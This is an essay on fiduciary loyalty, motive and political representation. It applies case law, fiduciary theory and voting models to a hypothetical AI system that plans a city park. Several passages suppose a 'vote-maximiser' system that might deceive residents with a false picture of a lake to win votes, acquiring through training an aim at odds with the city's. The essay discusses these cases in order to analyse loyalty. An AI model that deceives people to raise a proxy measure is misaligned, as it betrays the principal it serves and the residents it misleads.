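- They must get the user's consent before the system takes certain high-stakes actions, for instance in financial services.

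Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure alone wouldn't be enough, because users can't see the options that the system rejected. Their main example is Amazon's "Buy for Me", which buys products from other websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. Amazon doesn't tell users how the system weighs Amazon's own products against the alternatives. The example shows that Amazon has an opportunity and a motive to steer shoppers, but they don't present evidence that it does so.

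In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner proposed a draft bill that would prohibit AI systems from benefiting their providers at users' expense, but it may not become law. Lawsuits by users wouldn't be enough to enforce such a legal duty, because each user loses only a little and may never notice. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore also want companies to report serious incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency.

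A duty of this kind could help the city if the system's supplier had secretly arranged for it to favour the developer's plaza. It would do little for the residents, because the supplier would owe it to the user who delegated the task, which is the city. Kolt would go further and have AI systems serve interests beyond their users' own. That would cover the residents, but the system might then have to choose between them and a city that wanted only votes. Under section 8.06, a human agent who represents more than one principal in a transaction must tell each of them the facts that would affect their judgement. If the park system followed that rule, it would have to tell residents there was no money for the lake.

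## Does loyalty need the right motive or only the right result?

Suppose the city's consultant cares only about the bonus she gets for each vote. The architects draw accurate pictures, she proposes the woodland because it will win the most votes, and residents love the finished park. She has obeyed her instructions, hidden nothing and taken no money from the developer. Some legal scholars would say that she did her job and that her motive is legally irrelevant. Others would say that she used the city's power for the wrong purpose and was lucky that it turned out well. If the second group is right, a system that aims only to raise an indicator can't be loyal, however good its results.

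### The motive or the deed

Lionel Smith, who writes on trusts and fiduciary law, makes the case for motive in "The Motive, Not the Deed". In another essay, "Can We Be Obliged to Be Selfless?", he argues that loyalty is a condition on how a fiduciary uses her discretionary powers. It isn't strictly a duty, because nobody has a right to her loyalty in the way that a lender has a right to repayment. If she uses a power disloyally, a court can set aside what she did and treat it as though it had never happened.

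Suppose a will lets a man divide £90,000 among his three nieces however he thinks best. A court has no reason to interfere if he gives it all to the eldest because she needs an operation, but it can cancel the gift if he does so because she has secretly agreed to pay off his car loan. The will allowed him to give her the whole sum, so whether the court can cancel the gift depends on his motive.

Stephen Smith (2016), in *The Deed Not the Motive*, replies that fiduciaries need only fulfil their mandates, such as carrying out a trust or providing legal services. He says the law isn't concerned with whether they do so loyally, and shouldn't be. He even argues that in most fiduciary relationships people can't act loyally or disloyally, even if they want to.

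He therefore needs another explanation for the rules that seem to be about loyalty. He treats the ban on conflicts of interest as a precaution, like a rule against referees betting on their own matches. A referee who bets might still call every foul correctly, but it's safer to forbid it. The ban on unauthorised profits is part of the same precaution. If the consultant takes the developer's $5,000, she has to hand it over, and the judge doesn't need to know what she was thinking. On this view, most fiduciary law is a branch of contract law, broadly understood.

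Stephen Smith could say that the uncle with the car loan failed at his job, because he was supposed to benefit his nieces and part of the money went to him. But suppose the uncle gives everything to the eldest because the other two support a football team he dislikes. All the money goes to a niece, as the will permits. If a court should be able to cancel that gift too, Stephen Smith would have to say that the job was to divide the money for good reasons, which makes motive relevant again.

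Lionel Smith (2024), in *The Cough Drops on Loyalty*, answers that his critic overlooks what is special about acting for other people. Only the person who holds a power for someone else has authority to decide how to use it. A judge therefore can't cancel her decision just because it was a bad one, but can ask whether she used the power for the purposes for which she received it, which depends on her state of mind. Lionel Smith adds that Stephen Smith's work on remedies largely leaves aside "constitutive" orders, such as an order cancelling the uncle's gift, which change people's legal position rather than telling someone to pay or do something.

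The two views differ most when a job leaves a lot to the agent's judgement. If the city hires someone to plant 200 oaks, it can check her work by counting them. But if it also lets her choose which of three parks to plant them in, any of the three might be reasonable, and the only thing wrong with her choice may be her reasons for it.

Courts sometimes avoid the question. Galoob and Leib (2018), in *Fiduciary Loyalty, Inside and Out*, discuss an English case about Fassihi, the sales director of a small software distributor. He urged a colleague to bargain hard with the company's main supplier, which was plausibly good advice. But he was secretly trying to win the supplier's business for his own company, and the talks collapsed. The court held him liable for failing to tell his employer about his plan, without holding that the advice was disloyal.

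### Giving someone's interests a weight of their own

Galoob and Leib think that loyalty makes demands on how a fiduciary thinks. She has to consider her beneficiary's interests when she deliberates, act on that deliberation instead of a hidden aim, and be committed enough to keep doing so when circumstances change. (The *beneficiary* is the person a fiduciary serves, which in the park case is the city.)

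In one of their examples, the directors of Nine Systems, an American start-up, restructured its shares in 2002, cutting some investors' stake from 26% to 2%. A court later found the price fair, even generous, since the company had been worth almost nothing. But it held that the directors had breached their duties. They had valued the company in "handwritten scribbles" and held meetings on the Sabbath and other Jewish holidays, when they knew the only independent director couldn't come. This case is better evidence about procedure than about motive, because Stephen Smith could reply that a fair procedure was part of the directors' job.

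A saboteur is harder for Stephen Smith to explain. Suppose the consultant hates the mayor and proposes the woodland because she expects residents to loathe it and vote him out, but they love it. Galoob and Leib would call this a breach of loyalty, because they hold that even a failed attempt at betrayal is one. Smith would have to say that she fulfilled her mandate. You could accept that, since the city got a good park and can dismiss her anyway, but the city would surely want to check everything else she had done for it.

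They also compare an insensitive fiduciary to a clock that stopped at eight. If you look at it at eight o'clock, you'll read the right time but you won't know the time, because the clock would have shown eight whatever the time was. The vote-maximiser is more like a clock that copies another clock, and keeps good time until somebody moves the other clock's hands.

Requiring pure motives would exclude most professional fiduciaries, because they work for money. In a later paper, *Motives and Fiduciary Loyalty*, Galoob and Leib argue that loyalty has no such requirement. They hold that a person acts loyally towards someone only if her motives are compatible with robustly giving that person's interests "non-derivative significance", which means that those interests must matter to her for their own sake, and not only because serving them gets her something else. A lawyer can take a case for the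 fee, as long as she also gives weight to her client's interests for their own sake when she runs it.

The bonus alone therefore doesn't make the consultant disloyal. If she would refuse to draw the false lake even though it would earn her 80 more bonuses, she can want the money and still be loyal. But if she decides everything by the bonus, then she, like the vote-maximiser, cares about the city's wish for a park people like only because such parks usually win votes.

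The table shows what each view would most naturally imply if we treated the three park systems as people. We assume that the city wants a park residents will like and has left the choice to the system. The architects have drawn accurate pictures, so all three systems propose the woodland.

| | Stephen Smith | Lionel Smith | Galoob and Leib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote-maximiser | Does its job | Misuses its power | Disloyal |
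| Estimator | Does its job | Uses its power properly | Can be loyal |
| Order-taker | Does its job | Probably misuses its power | Probably disloyal |

On Stephen Smith's view, the vote-maximiser fails the city only when it draws the lake. The order-taker does badly on the other two views because we assumed that the city wanted it to use its judgement, and the order-taker doesn't. Galoob and Leib cite a comment in the Restatement about an agent who flips a coin to decide something the principal left to her discretion. According to the comment, she breaches her duty even if she would have made the same choice after honestly trying to inform herself. A poll is much better evidence than a coin, but the order-taker would follow the poll even after the developer's misleading mailing. If the city had wanted the poll to decide, the order-taker would have had no discretion to misuse, and its motive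 would hardly matter.

None of this requires a fiduciary to have warm feelings. Galoob and Leib discuss Vinson Washington, an American sentenced to death for murder, who argued on appeal that his lawyer had hated him. The court held that the hatred didn't matter in itself, but would have mattered if it had led the lawyer to sabotage the defence and so changed the outcome.

Galoob and Leib acknowledge that courts rarely enforce loyalty strictly. One of their explanations is that strict enforcement could be self-defeating, because someone who serves a client only out of fear of being sued has the wrong motive.

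### The proper purpose rule

English judges already examine motives when directors use their powers. Under the *proper purpose rule*, which Parliament wrote into the Companies Act 2006, directors may use a power only for the purposes for which it was given. The most important recent case on the rule is the UK Supreme Court's *Eclairs Group Ltd v JKX Oil & Gas plc* (2015).

JKX was an English company that produced oil and gas, mainly in Russia and Ukraine. In 2013 its directors came to suspect two shareholders, Eclairs and Glengary, of planning a corporate raid, an attempt to take control without paying the other shareholders a proper price. Together they held 39% of the shares. JKX's rules let the board question shareholders about agreements over their shares. If the board had reasonable cause to believe that an answer was false, it could suspend the votes attached to those shares.

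Eclairs and Glengary denied having an agreement. The board didn't believe them and suspended their votes less than a week before the annual meeting, where Eclairs was campaigning against five of the board's resolutions.

The board's suspicions were reasonable, and the company's rules allowed it to suspend the votes. But the trial judge found that four of the seven directors who took part had acted mainly to get the resolutions through. He cancelled the suspension, even though they sincerely thought this would benefit the company. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision by two to one, partly because the shareholders could have kept their votes by telling the truth.

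The Supreme Court unanimously restored the trial judge's decision. Lord Sumption, who gave the main judgment, held that the power had three purposes: to make shareholders answer, to protect the company from making decisions in ignorance, and to penalise shareholders who didn't. Winning a vote wasn't one of them, though it might be a side effect of using the power properly. He explained that the rule covers acts within a power's scope but "done for an improper reason", so the test is "necessarily subjective".

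Langford and Ramsay, in *The Proper Purpose Rule as a Constraint on Directors' Autonomy*, think this is only partly right. A court determines why the directors actually acted, but it decides for itself what the power is for. JKX's directors were not helped by their honest belief that they were using their powers properly.

The case strongly supports Lionel Smith's view. If the same directors had suspended the same votes on the same day to get the information, the suspension would have been valid. If the park system were a person with a legal power to choose the plan, the rule would apply in much the same way. The city lets it choose so that residents will get a park they like. When the vote-maximiser picks the woodland to win votes, it makes a choice it is entitled to make, but for a purpose that isn't the city's.

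The Court of Appeal had also worried that judges would have to inquire into directors' minds during a fast-moving fight for control. Lord Sumption was unimpressed, since the trial judge had heard the case within seven weeks. In *The Jurisprudence of Mixed Motives*, Verstein likewise argues that judging motives is far more workable than people think. He found that nearly all the fields he studied, from employment discrimination to income tax, use one of just four standards for mixed motives.

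### When either purpose would have been enough

Company directors often have several purposes at once. Judges had usually looked for the main one, but Lord Sumption pointed out that this could mean the purpose directors felt most strongly about. When all their reasons favour the same decision, directors have no need to rank them, and any ranking they give later in court is likely to be artificial and defensive.

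Lord Sumption proposed that a court should cancel the directors' decision if they would not have made it without the improper purpose, however good their other reasons were. If they would have made it anyway, it should stand. The directors have still breached their duty by letting an improper purpose influence them, but he saw no injustice for a court to put right in that case.

He took the idea from a 1938 Australian judgment and also found it in *Howard Smith v Ampol*, a 1970s case. The directors had issued new shares during a takeover battle. Their company needed the money, but they wouldn't have raised it in that way at that time if they hadn't wanted to turn two hostile shareholders' majority into a minority.

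Lord Hodge agreed with Lord Sumption. The other three judges, a majority, left the point open because the court hadn't heard full argument on it. The point might have mattered to JKX, since the trial judge thought it "virtually inevitable" that the board would have suspended the votes for proper reasons alone, but the company hadn't argued this in time. Lord Sumption also said that a proper purpose counts only if directors had it in mind when they made the decision.

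His test gives an awkward answer when either purpose alone would have been enough. Suppose a council lets Ruth, its parks officer, remove a plan from the vote if its picture is inaccurate. She removes the plaza because its picture shows a false lake, which is a proper purpose. She also wants the woodland to win because she thinks it would be better for the town, and the council didn't give her the power for that. Carl has the same job in another city and removes a plaza there for the same two reasons. Imagine we could measure the strength of their reasons in points, and each of them removes a plan when the reasons for doing so total at least 10.

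| | Correcting the picture | Helping the woodland | If judges look for the stronger purpose | On Lord Sumption's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 12 | 15 | Cancelled | Stands |
| Carl | 7 | 5 | Stands | Cancelled |

Ruth's decision stands because she would still have had 12 points without her wish to help the woodland. But that wish was her stronger motive, and at 15 points it was enough for her to remove the plaza even if the plaza's picture had been perfectly accurate. Carl's decision falls because he needed both reasons to reach 10 points, even though he cared more about accuracy than about the woodland.

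Lord Sumption's question also can't tell us why Ruth acted. She would have removed the plaza without her first purpose, and she would have removed it without her second. If a purpose explains a decision only when the decision depended on it, neither of them explains hers, though she plainly acted on both. (Ward and colleagues' formal definition of intention handles this better. We would have to guarantee both outcomes before she lost her reason to act, so by that definition she intends both.)

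Lord Sumption could reply that he was asking whether Ruth's improper purpose had caused an injustice, not trying to explain her behaviour or judge her character. The developer has little ground to complain that she removed a false picture. That seems a good reason to let her decision stand, but it gives us little reason to trust her with the next one, when the picture may be accurate.

A park system with mixed motives could be like Ruth. If it cares about both votes and what residents prefer, either motive might lead it to choose the woodland from accurate pictures, and that choice would pass Lord Sumption's test. Proposing the plaza with the false lake would fail the test, because only the system's concern for votes would lead it to do so. A system that cared only about votes would fail even if it chose the woodland, because it would have no proper purpose.

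### Judging AI systems by objective standards

A judge can question a director about her reasons, but an AI system may not have reasons in the same sense. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that today's AI programs don't have intentions the way humans do. If liability depends on intention, people might escape it by using a program to do the harm.

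They propose that courts either presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or disregard intention and hold the people who design and run the program to an objective standard. That standard would usually be reasonable care, but a company that uses AI for a fiduciary's work would owe its clients the highest standard of care. Nobody should be able to get a lighter duty by replacing a human agent with a program.

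Ayres and Balkin think the law often considers people's actual states of mind to protect their liberty. People would censor themselves if a court could punish them for a remark that a stranger found threatening, whatever they meant by it. A program has no liberty to protect, and the risk of a lawsuit won't make it censor itself.

If the park system draws the false lake, the city wouldn't have to prove under objective standards that the system wanted votes or anything else. The city could argue that a careful supplier would have checked the leaflet against the budget. The supplier couldn't defend itself by saying that its program meant no harm, and the court wouldn't have to decide whether Searle or Dennett was right about machines.

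Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are less ready to give up on intention. They cite experiments in which AI agents persisted in goals and developed strategies. They propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional under a particular legal rule, without making the system a legal person.

If Stephen Smith is right, using objective standards loses very little. But if loyalty does concern motive, those standards miss a kind of disloyalty that does no visible harm. As long as the architects draw the pictures, the vote-maximiser and the estimator make the same proposal, so a judge who looks only at their conduct has to treat them alike.

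Presuming that people intend whatever is foreseeable doesn't solve this. It is foreseeable that the woodland will win the vote and that residents will enjoy it, so a court would presume that both systems intend both results. The presumption would also have erased the distinction Lord Sumption insisted on in the JKX case, between a decision's purpose and its incidental consequences. All the directors knew that suspending the votes would help the resolutions pass, including any whose main purpose was to get the information, so the court would have had to presume that they all intended that result.

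Galoob and Leib think that an automated financial adviser programmed to favour its maker's own products over better ones would violate the duty of loyalty, because the people behind it are betraying the client. They are less sure about "black-box" algorithms, whose workings even their programmers can't follow, since these don't seem to lend themselves to betrayal in the same way. A system trained on votes doesn't fit neatly into either group. Nobody programmed it to mislead residents, but its training may have given it an aim that conflicts with the city's.

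Courts could recover part of what they lose by making tests of motive part of the supplier's duty of care. Before selling the park system, the supplier would have to check whether the system keeps proposing the woodland when another plan would get more votes. A judge would then only have to decide whether the supplier ran sensible tests and acted on the results. But if the supplier did all this and still missed the problem, the city couldn't use the motive behind the system's choice to get that choice cancelled. Eclairs and Glengary got a decision by JKX's board cancelled on that basis.

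## Do representatives who seek only votes act for the voters?

A court can cancel a company's decision because its directors used their power for the wrong purpose, but no court would cancel a mayor's decision to build a park because the mayor wanted to win the next election. Elections give politicians a reason to seek votes, and some theories of democracy depend on politicians doing so. Politicians also serve thousands of people who disagree with each other, so even a mayor who cares only about acting for residents has to decide what that involves.

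### Delegates and trustees

The American political theorist Hanna Pitkin gave the most influential account of political representation in the 1960s. On her account, representing people means acting in their interest "in a manner responsive to their wishes", as the article *Political Representation* in the journal *Raisons politiques* puts it. A representative should be neither an independent expert nor someone who only carries out orders.

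Pitkin rejects the idea that representatives should do whatever the people they represent would do. Suppose Jones sends you to a financial conference because he is hopeless with figures. If you imitated him, you would panic and make a bad decision, which is what he sent you there to avoid. You could instead do what he wants or what is good for him, but these may conflict.

Politicians have argued for centuries over whether a representative should be a *delegate*, who follows constituents' preferences, or a *trustee*, who follows her own judgement. The most famous trustee is Edmund Burke, who told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that the man they had elected was "not a member of Bristol" but a member of Parliament, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* recounts. He later supported freer trade with Ireland, which many Bristol merchants opposed, and in 1780 he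 gave up the seat because he was going to lose it.

The order-taker is a delegate, since it proposes whichever plan wins the trial poll. The estimator uses its own judgement, but only to work out which park residents prefer. It isn't quite a trustee, because a trustee might build a flood barrier even if nobody wanted one.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pitkin thought that theorists shouldn't try to resolve the conflict, because representatives and the people they represent both need some autonomy. A representative may therefore go against her constituents' wishes, but she needs a good reason and should be able to explain it to them. A politician who cares only about votes will explain her decision if that wins more votes than staying silent.

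### Public service as a by-product

The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter thought democracy could work even if politicians didn't set out to serve anyone. Hindmoor quotes his definition of democracy as an arrangement in which people acquire the power to decide through "a competitive struggle for the people's vote". Schumpeter compared politicians to businesses. A shoe company makes shoes for profit, but its customers still get shoes.

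In *An Economic Theory of Democracy*, Downs (1957) models parties that choose policies to win elections and citizens who each vote for the party they think will benefit them most. To plan its policies, a government in this model has to work out how its actions affect votes, as the vote-maximiser does.

Suppose two parties disagree about how much of the lot to plant with trees, and five residents want 10%, 30%, 50%, 60% and 90%. If one party offers 60% and the other 50%, the second wins by three votes to two. An offer of 40% would also lose to 50%. Both parties therefore end up offering 50%, which is what the resident in the middle wants, even if both party leaders dislike trees.

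This result depends on many assumptions, which Grofman (2004) lists in *Downs and Two Party Convergence*. These include having only two parties, one round of voting and one dimension on which policies differ. Violating almost any of them is likely to make the parties' positions diverge. If residents also disagree about lighting, for instance, there may be no middle position that beats all the others.

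What politicians compete for also matters. Strom (1990), in *A Behavioral Theory of Competitive Political Parties*, distinguishes parties that seek votes from those that seek office or particular policies. A party that seeks office can stop campaigning once it is sure to win, but one that seeks votes always wants more votes.

The most demanding assumption concerns the voters. In the model, they choose the party they *think* will benefit them most, so competition rewards parties for looking beneficial. Schumpeter himself observed that the average citizen puts less disciplined effort into a political problem than into a game of bridge. This is understandable, because one vote almost never changes the result of a large election. But it means that parties can win votes by only seeming to benefit voters, and a rival will expose the deception only if doing so wins votes too.

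If electoral competition works, a mayor who seeks only votes gives residents roughly what they want. On Edlich and Vandieken's account, he also acts on their behalf, because he uses powers he holds as their representative, even though electing him doesn't by itself make them his principals in law. But he doesn't act for their sake. He is like a lawyer who argues her client's case well because she wants the fee, except that residents decide whether to vote for him before they know how his policies will turn out.

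### Following a poll that is wrong

Politicians *pander* when they choose the policy voters think is best while knowing that another would be better for voters. According to Snyder (2011), Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts defined pandering roughly this way in 2001. They found that politicians who seek re-election won't always pander, and can sometimes improve their chances by doing something unpopular that is good for voters.

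*The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) gives a simple model of when politicians pander. Suppose a mayor is choosing between two parks, a woodland and a plaza. A soil survey shows him that the woodland would be better, but a poll shows that residents think the plaza would be. He wants what they would want if they had read the survey. Building the better park is worth 10 points to him, and another term in office is worth 15. If residents won't find out which park is better before the election, they take an unpopular choice as a sign that he doesn't share their aims, and vote him out. He therefore builds the plaza, because he gets 15 points if he builds it and wins, but only 10 if he builds the woodland and loses.

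Now suppose there is a probability q that residents will find out in time. If they do, they re-elect him only if he chose the better park. If they don't, they re-elect him only if he chose the plaza. His expected points are then

woodland: 10 + 15q

plaza: 15(1 − q)

The mayor panders if q is below one in six. As q rises further, elections begin to improve the behaviour of mayors who don't share residents' aims. Once q is above two in three, even a mayor who prefers the worse park will build the better one, because the risk of losing another term outweighs the 10 points he would gain.

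We can use the model to compare elected officials with the alternatives. Suppose a city has to choose plans for two parks, one after the other. For each park, the more popular plan has a 60% chance of being the better one. Officials always know which plan is better, but only 70% of them want what informed residents would want, and the others want the opposite.

| Who decides | Average number of right choices out of two |
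|---|---|
| Residents, by referendum | 1.20 |
| An official whom voters can't remove | 1.40 |
| An elected mayor who cares most about his job, if residents find out too late | 1.30 |
| An elected mayor who cares most about the park, if residents find out too late | 1.44 |
| An elected mayor who cares most about his job, if residents usually find out in time | 1.70 |

The mayor who cares most about keeping his job gives the best result if residents find out quickly whether he was right, and one of the worst if they find out too late. In that case, he follows the poll on the first park and his own wishes on the second, so the city would do better with an official who never faces an election.

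Maskin and Tirole also conclude that following public opinion affects what officials bother to learn. A mayor who is going to follow the poll anyway has no reason to pay for an expensive soil survey, but he will pay for the poll. In their model the money spent on polling is wasted, though they acknowledge that this may be too harsh, because they assume that officials can learn nothing from public opinion about which policy is better. They suggest leaving highly technical decisions to officials whom voters can't remove.

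Snyder describes later work by Shotts and Scott Ashworth which found that even a good local newspaper can make politicians more likely to choose a popular policy over a sensible one. In their model, voters re-elect a politician who does something popular unless they learn that it was wrong, but re-elect one who does something unpopular only if they learn that it was right. A newspaper that sometimes makes mistakes might wrongly attack an unpopular but sensible decision, so a mayor worried about re-election may do what is popular instead. He might be more willing to make the unpopular decision if the newspaper criticised him only when the evidence against him was overwhelming.

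Some people would not call the mayor's choice of the plaza a failure, because a delegate would also build what residents asked for. Maskin and Tirole take the trustee view, that people elect representatives to make better decisions than they could make themselves. But a conscientious delegate would first show residents the survey, so that they could change their minds. The panderer wants to build whatever residents already believe in, and will mention the survey only if that helps him.

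### What politicians do with polls

Snyder gives the example of Earl Warren, the governor of California, who denounced a plan to make university staff swear a loyalty oath. Seven months later, during a difficult re-election campaign in 1950, he proposed a law requiring all state employees to swear that they weren't Communists. Polls showed that the public was frightened and wanted such laws. According to Shotts, Warren's later writings show that he knew the oath went against the spirit of the First Amendment and probably wouldn't work.

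One governor's example can't show how common pandering is. *Guise and Pols*, in The American Prospect, points out that Americans tend to believe both that politicians slavishly follow polls and that they ignore the public in favour of special interests. In *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000), the political scientists Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro rejected the first belief, arguing that politicians mostly use polls to find words that will win support for policies they have already chosen. Their main case was Bill Clinton's attempt to reform American health care, in which the White House settled on the policy and then used polls to decide how to present it.

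A mayor who did this would decide on the plaza, then poll residents on whether they preferred the description "town square" or "sunny meeting place". In one way he would be less responsive than a panderer, who at least lets the poll affect which park gets built. If the words are accurate, he is only trying to persuade people, which trustees have to do as well. But residents who answer his poll may think they are helping to choose the park, when he is using their answers only to decide how to promote it.

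Other evidence suggests that public opinion does affect policy. Canes-Wrone and Shotts (2004) studied 235 proposals that presidents made for the federal budget between 1972 and 1999. Newswise's *Presidential Responsiveness in Election Year Politics* describes presidents as most responsive to public opinion when they are about to seek re-election. Presidents whose approval ratings were well above or below average were the most inclined to take unpopular positions.

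This pattern resembles the test in which we guarantee an agent its votes and see whether its behaviour changes. A very popular president is almost sure to win and a very unpopular one is almost sure to lose, so neither has much to gain by following public opinion on the budget. If such presidents depart from opinion more often, other presidents probably follow it partly to win votes. The evidence from presidents is only a rough version of this test, because popular presidents may differ from the rest in other ways, such as being more confident in their own judgement.

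Maskin and Tirole cite research on other officials that supports the same conclusion. US governors who face term limits behave differently from those who don't, and household electricity is cheaper in states that elect their regulators than in states that appoint them. We can't tell from the prices alone whether elected regulators serve the public better. They may be standing up to electricity companies, or keeping bills low by delaying repairs, which voters won't notice until the power fails.

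Jacobs and Shapiro could be right about the health plan even if elections made presidents more responsive to public opinion on the budget. A politician might follow public opinion just before an election and try to change it during the rest of his term.

### Voters who don't exist yet

In 2003, the political theorist Jane Mansbridge used the term *anticipatory representation* for representatives' attempts to please the people who will vote in the next election. She pointed out that many representatives do this, though we usually picture them keeping promises to the people who elected them. A mayor who expects residents to love the woodland once the trees have grown may plant it against their current wishes and hope they change their minds before the election.

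Maskin and Tirole's model includes a similar motive, which they call forward-looking pandering. Their mayor makes so many right choices when residents find out in time how the park turned out, because he wants their approval once they know. But the residents in the model learn facts without changing their aims. Mansbridge's voters can change their minds in other ways between elections, so a politician has an incentive to educate them, and also to manipulate them.

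Lisa Disch, another political theorist, goes further and argues that representation helps form the preferences that representatives are supposed to answer to. Many survey answers are unstable, so a politician who waited for residents to develop settled views on drainage might never act. When a councillor campaigns for "a park for young families", she gives people who had never thought of themselves as a group a reason to want the same thing. On Disch's view, to judge the councillor we have to ask whether these people can challenge her account of them, as well as compare what she does with what they wanted beforehand.

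This seems to make responsiveness circular, since a politician could create a preference and then take credit for satisfying it. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* tries to avoid this by separating two meanings of "represent". A councillor represents the people of the north side when she acts for them. She also represents them *as* young families short of playgrounds, a description they may or may not accept. The people existed before she described them, so she can be responsive or unresponsive to them. But they may not have thought of themselves as young families with a common cause until she did.

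A pensioner on the north side can therefore reasonably complain that the description leaves him out, even if the councillor's campaign has persuaded all his neighbours and she wins the next election easily.

### Acting for a divided public

Suppose a third of a city's residents want a park with trees and a football pitch but no café, another third want trees and a café but no pitch, and the rest want a pitch and a café but no trees. If the city holds a separate vote on each feature, all three win by two to one. The city then builds a crowded park with all three, which nobody asked for, even though every resident had a clear preference and each vote was accurate.

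Votes also leave out how much people care. Suppose 600 residents would each gain one unit of enjoyment from floodlights on the sports ground, while 400 who live beside it would each lose three units from lack of sleep. The floodlights win by 600 to 400 and leave residents 600 units worse off in total. (This assumes that we can compare one person's enjoyment with another's sleep, which some economists would dispute.)

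Maskin and Tirole extend their model to such cases. Suppose floodlights benefit the town by 10 if the glare is mild, but harm it by 30 if the glare keeps the neighbours awake. The majority wants them either way. 40% of officials always side with the majority, 20% always side with the neighbours, and 40% find out how bad the glare is and do what is best overall. Elected officials care more about the decision than about keeping their jobs. The table gives the average benefit to the town from two such decisions.

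| Chance that the glare is mild | Referendum | Elected official | Official whom voters can't remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −20.0 | −5.8 | −4.0 |
| 90% | 12.0 | 13.1 | 12.0 |
| 98% | 18.4 | 16.7 | 15.2 |

The referendum does best when the minority has little to lose, the elected official when it has a moderate amount to lose, and the official whom voters can't remove when it has a lot to lose. Maskin and Tirole suggest that the US Constitution works somewhat like this, because it leaves most decisions to elected politicians but lets federal judges make the final decision when a constitutional right is at stake.

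If the elected official cared most about keeping his job, he would back the floodlights on the first decision even if he knew about the glare. A vote-seeker may also ignore most of the majority. If 400 residents will vote for him whatever he does and another 400 never will, he has a reason to please only the remaining 200, and he could win without giving any weight to what the other 800 want.

A divided public may have no single preference to act on, so acting for it might instead mean choosing what is best for residents overall, or giving everyone's interests some weight and then deciding by a procedure that the losers can accept. The official who weighs the glare against the enjoyment does the first, and a city that holds hearings for the neighbours before a binding vote does something like the second. A mayor who only counts votes does neither, though he may be part of a system that does.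 The article in *Raisons politiques* treats representation as a feature of the whole system rather than of one person, and describes a national interest emerging from the interaction of local representatives. A council with a member from the streets beside the sports ground can represent the town even if each member only wants to be re-elected.

### Whom does a machine act for?

It is clear which town a mayor represents, but it may be unclear whether an AI system acts for the person who uses it, the company that designed it or the public whose government regulates it. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma calls this the *moral proxy problem*. She assumes that today's systems can't be morally responsible for what they do, and treats them as proxies that make decisions on some human's behalf. A system might be a proxy for *low-level* agents, such as the owner of a self-driving car,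 or for *high-level* agents, such as designers and regulators, who can control many systems at once.

Thoma argues that the answer affects how much risk a system should take. Suppose a rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Going to the second would save more people on average (1.5 rather than one), but many people would choose the first, and Thoma thinks this is neither irrational nor immoral.

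Suppose a designer has to settle 100 such choices at once, with independent outcomes. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always taking the gamble saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. The cautious policy looks unreasonable for the designer. A human coordinator might face this choice once in a lifetime, but a designer who programs every rescue centre in the country faces it many times.

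The standard way of building AI systems already favours the designer's side. Developers usually give a system a measure of how well it has met its goals and have it maximise the average of that measure, regardless of how widely the outcomes vary.

The same conflict could arise over parks. Suppose the sports ground is sure to please 500 residents. The woodland has a 60% chance of pleasing 900, but if the trees die it will please only 200. The woodland would please 620 on average, but a city that gets only one park might sensibly prefer the sports ground. A company that sells the system to 100 such cities can be almost certain that woodlands would please more people in total than sports grounds, as long as the trees in different cities don't die from a shared cause. If the system acts for the city, it may propose the sports ground, but if it acts for everyone the company serves, it should propose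 the woodland, even though the trees will die in about 40 cities.

Thoma accepts that having everyone agree on one setting for all the systems works when people gain by coordinating, as when self-driving cars all drive in a way that prevents traffic jams. But a cautious city gains nothing by agreeing to the gamble, because one city's dead trees don't help another city's trees to grow.

Thoma leaves open which side a system should take. One reason to take the low-level side is that reasonable people disagree about risk, and a company or government arguably shouldn't impose one view on them. It also seems unfair to blame users for a gamble that makes sense only as part of a policy covering thousands of cases. On the other hand, designers do make thousands of choices at once, and it's hard to ask them to ignore the extra deaths that a cautious design would almost certainly cause.

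A system also cannot act for both sides, since it has to either take the gamble or refuse it. This is a problem for the popular view that designers and users share responsibility for what a system does, because each could fairly object to answering for a choice that only the other had reason to make. Taking the high-level side would also give companies and governments control over decisions that individuals used to make. Residents who could vote out a reckless mayor may have nobody to vote against when their town's park system gambles on behalf of 99 other cities.
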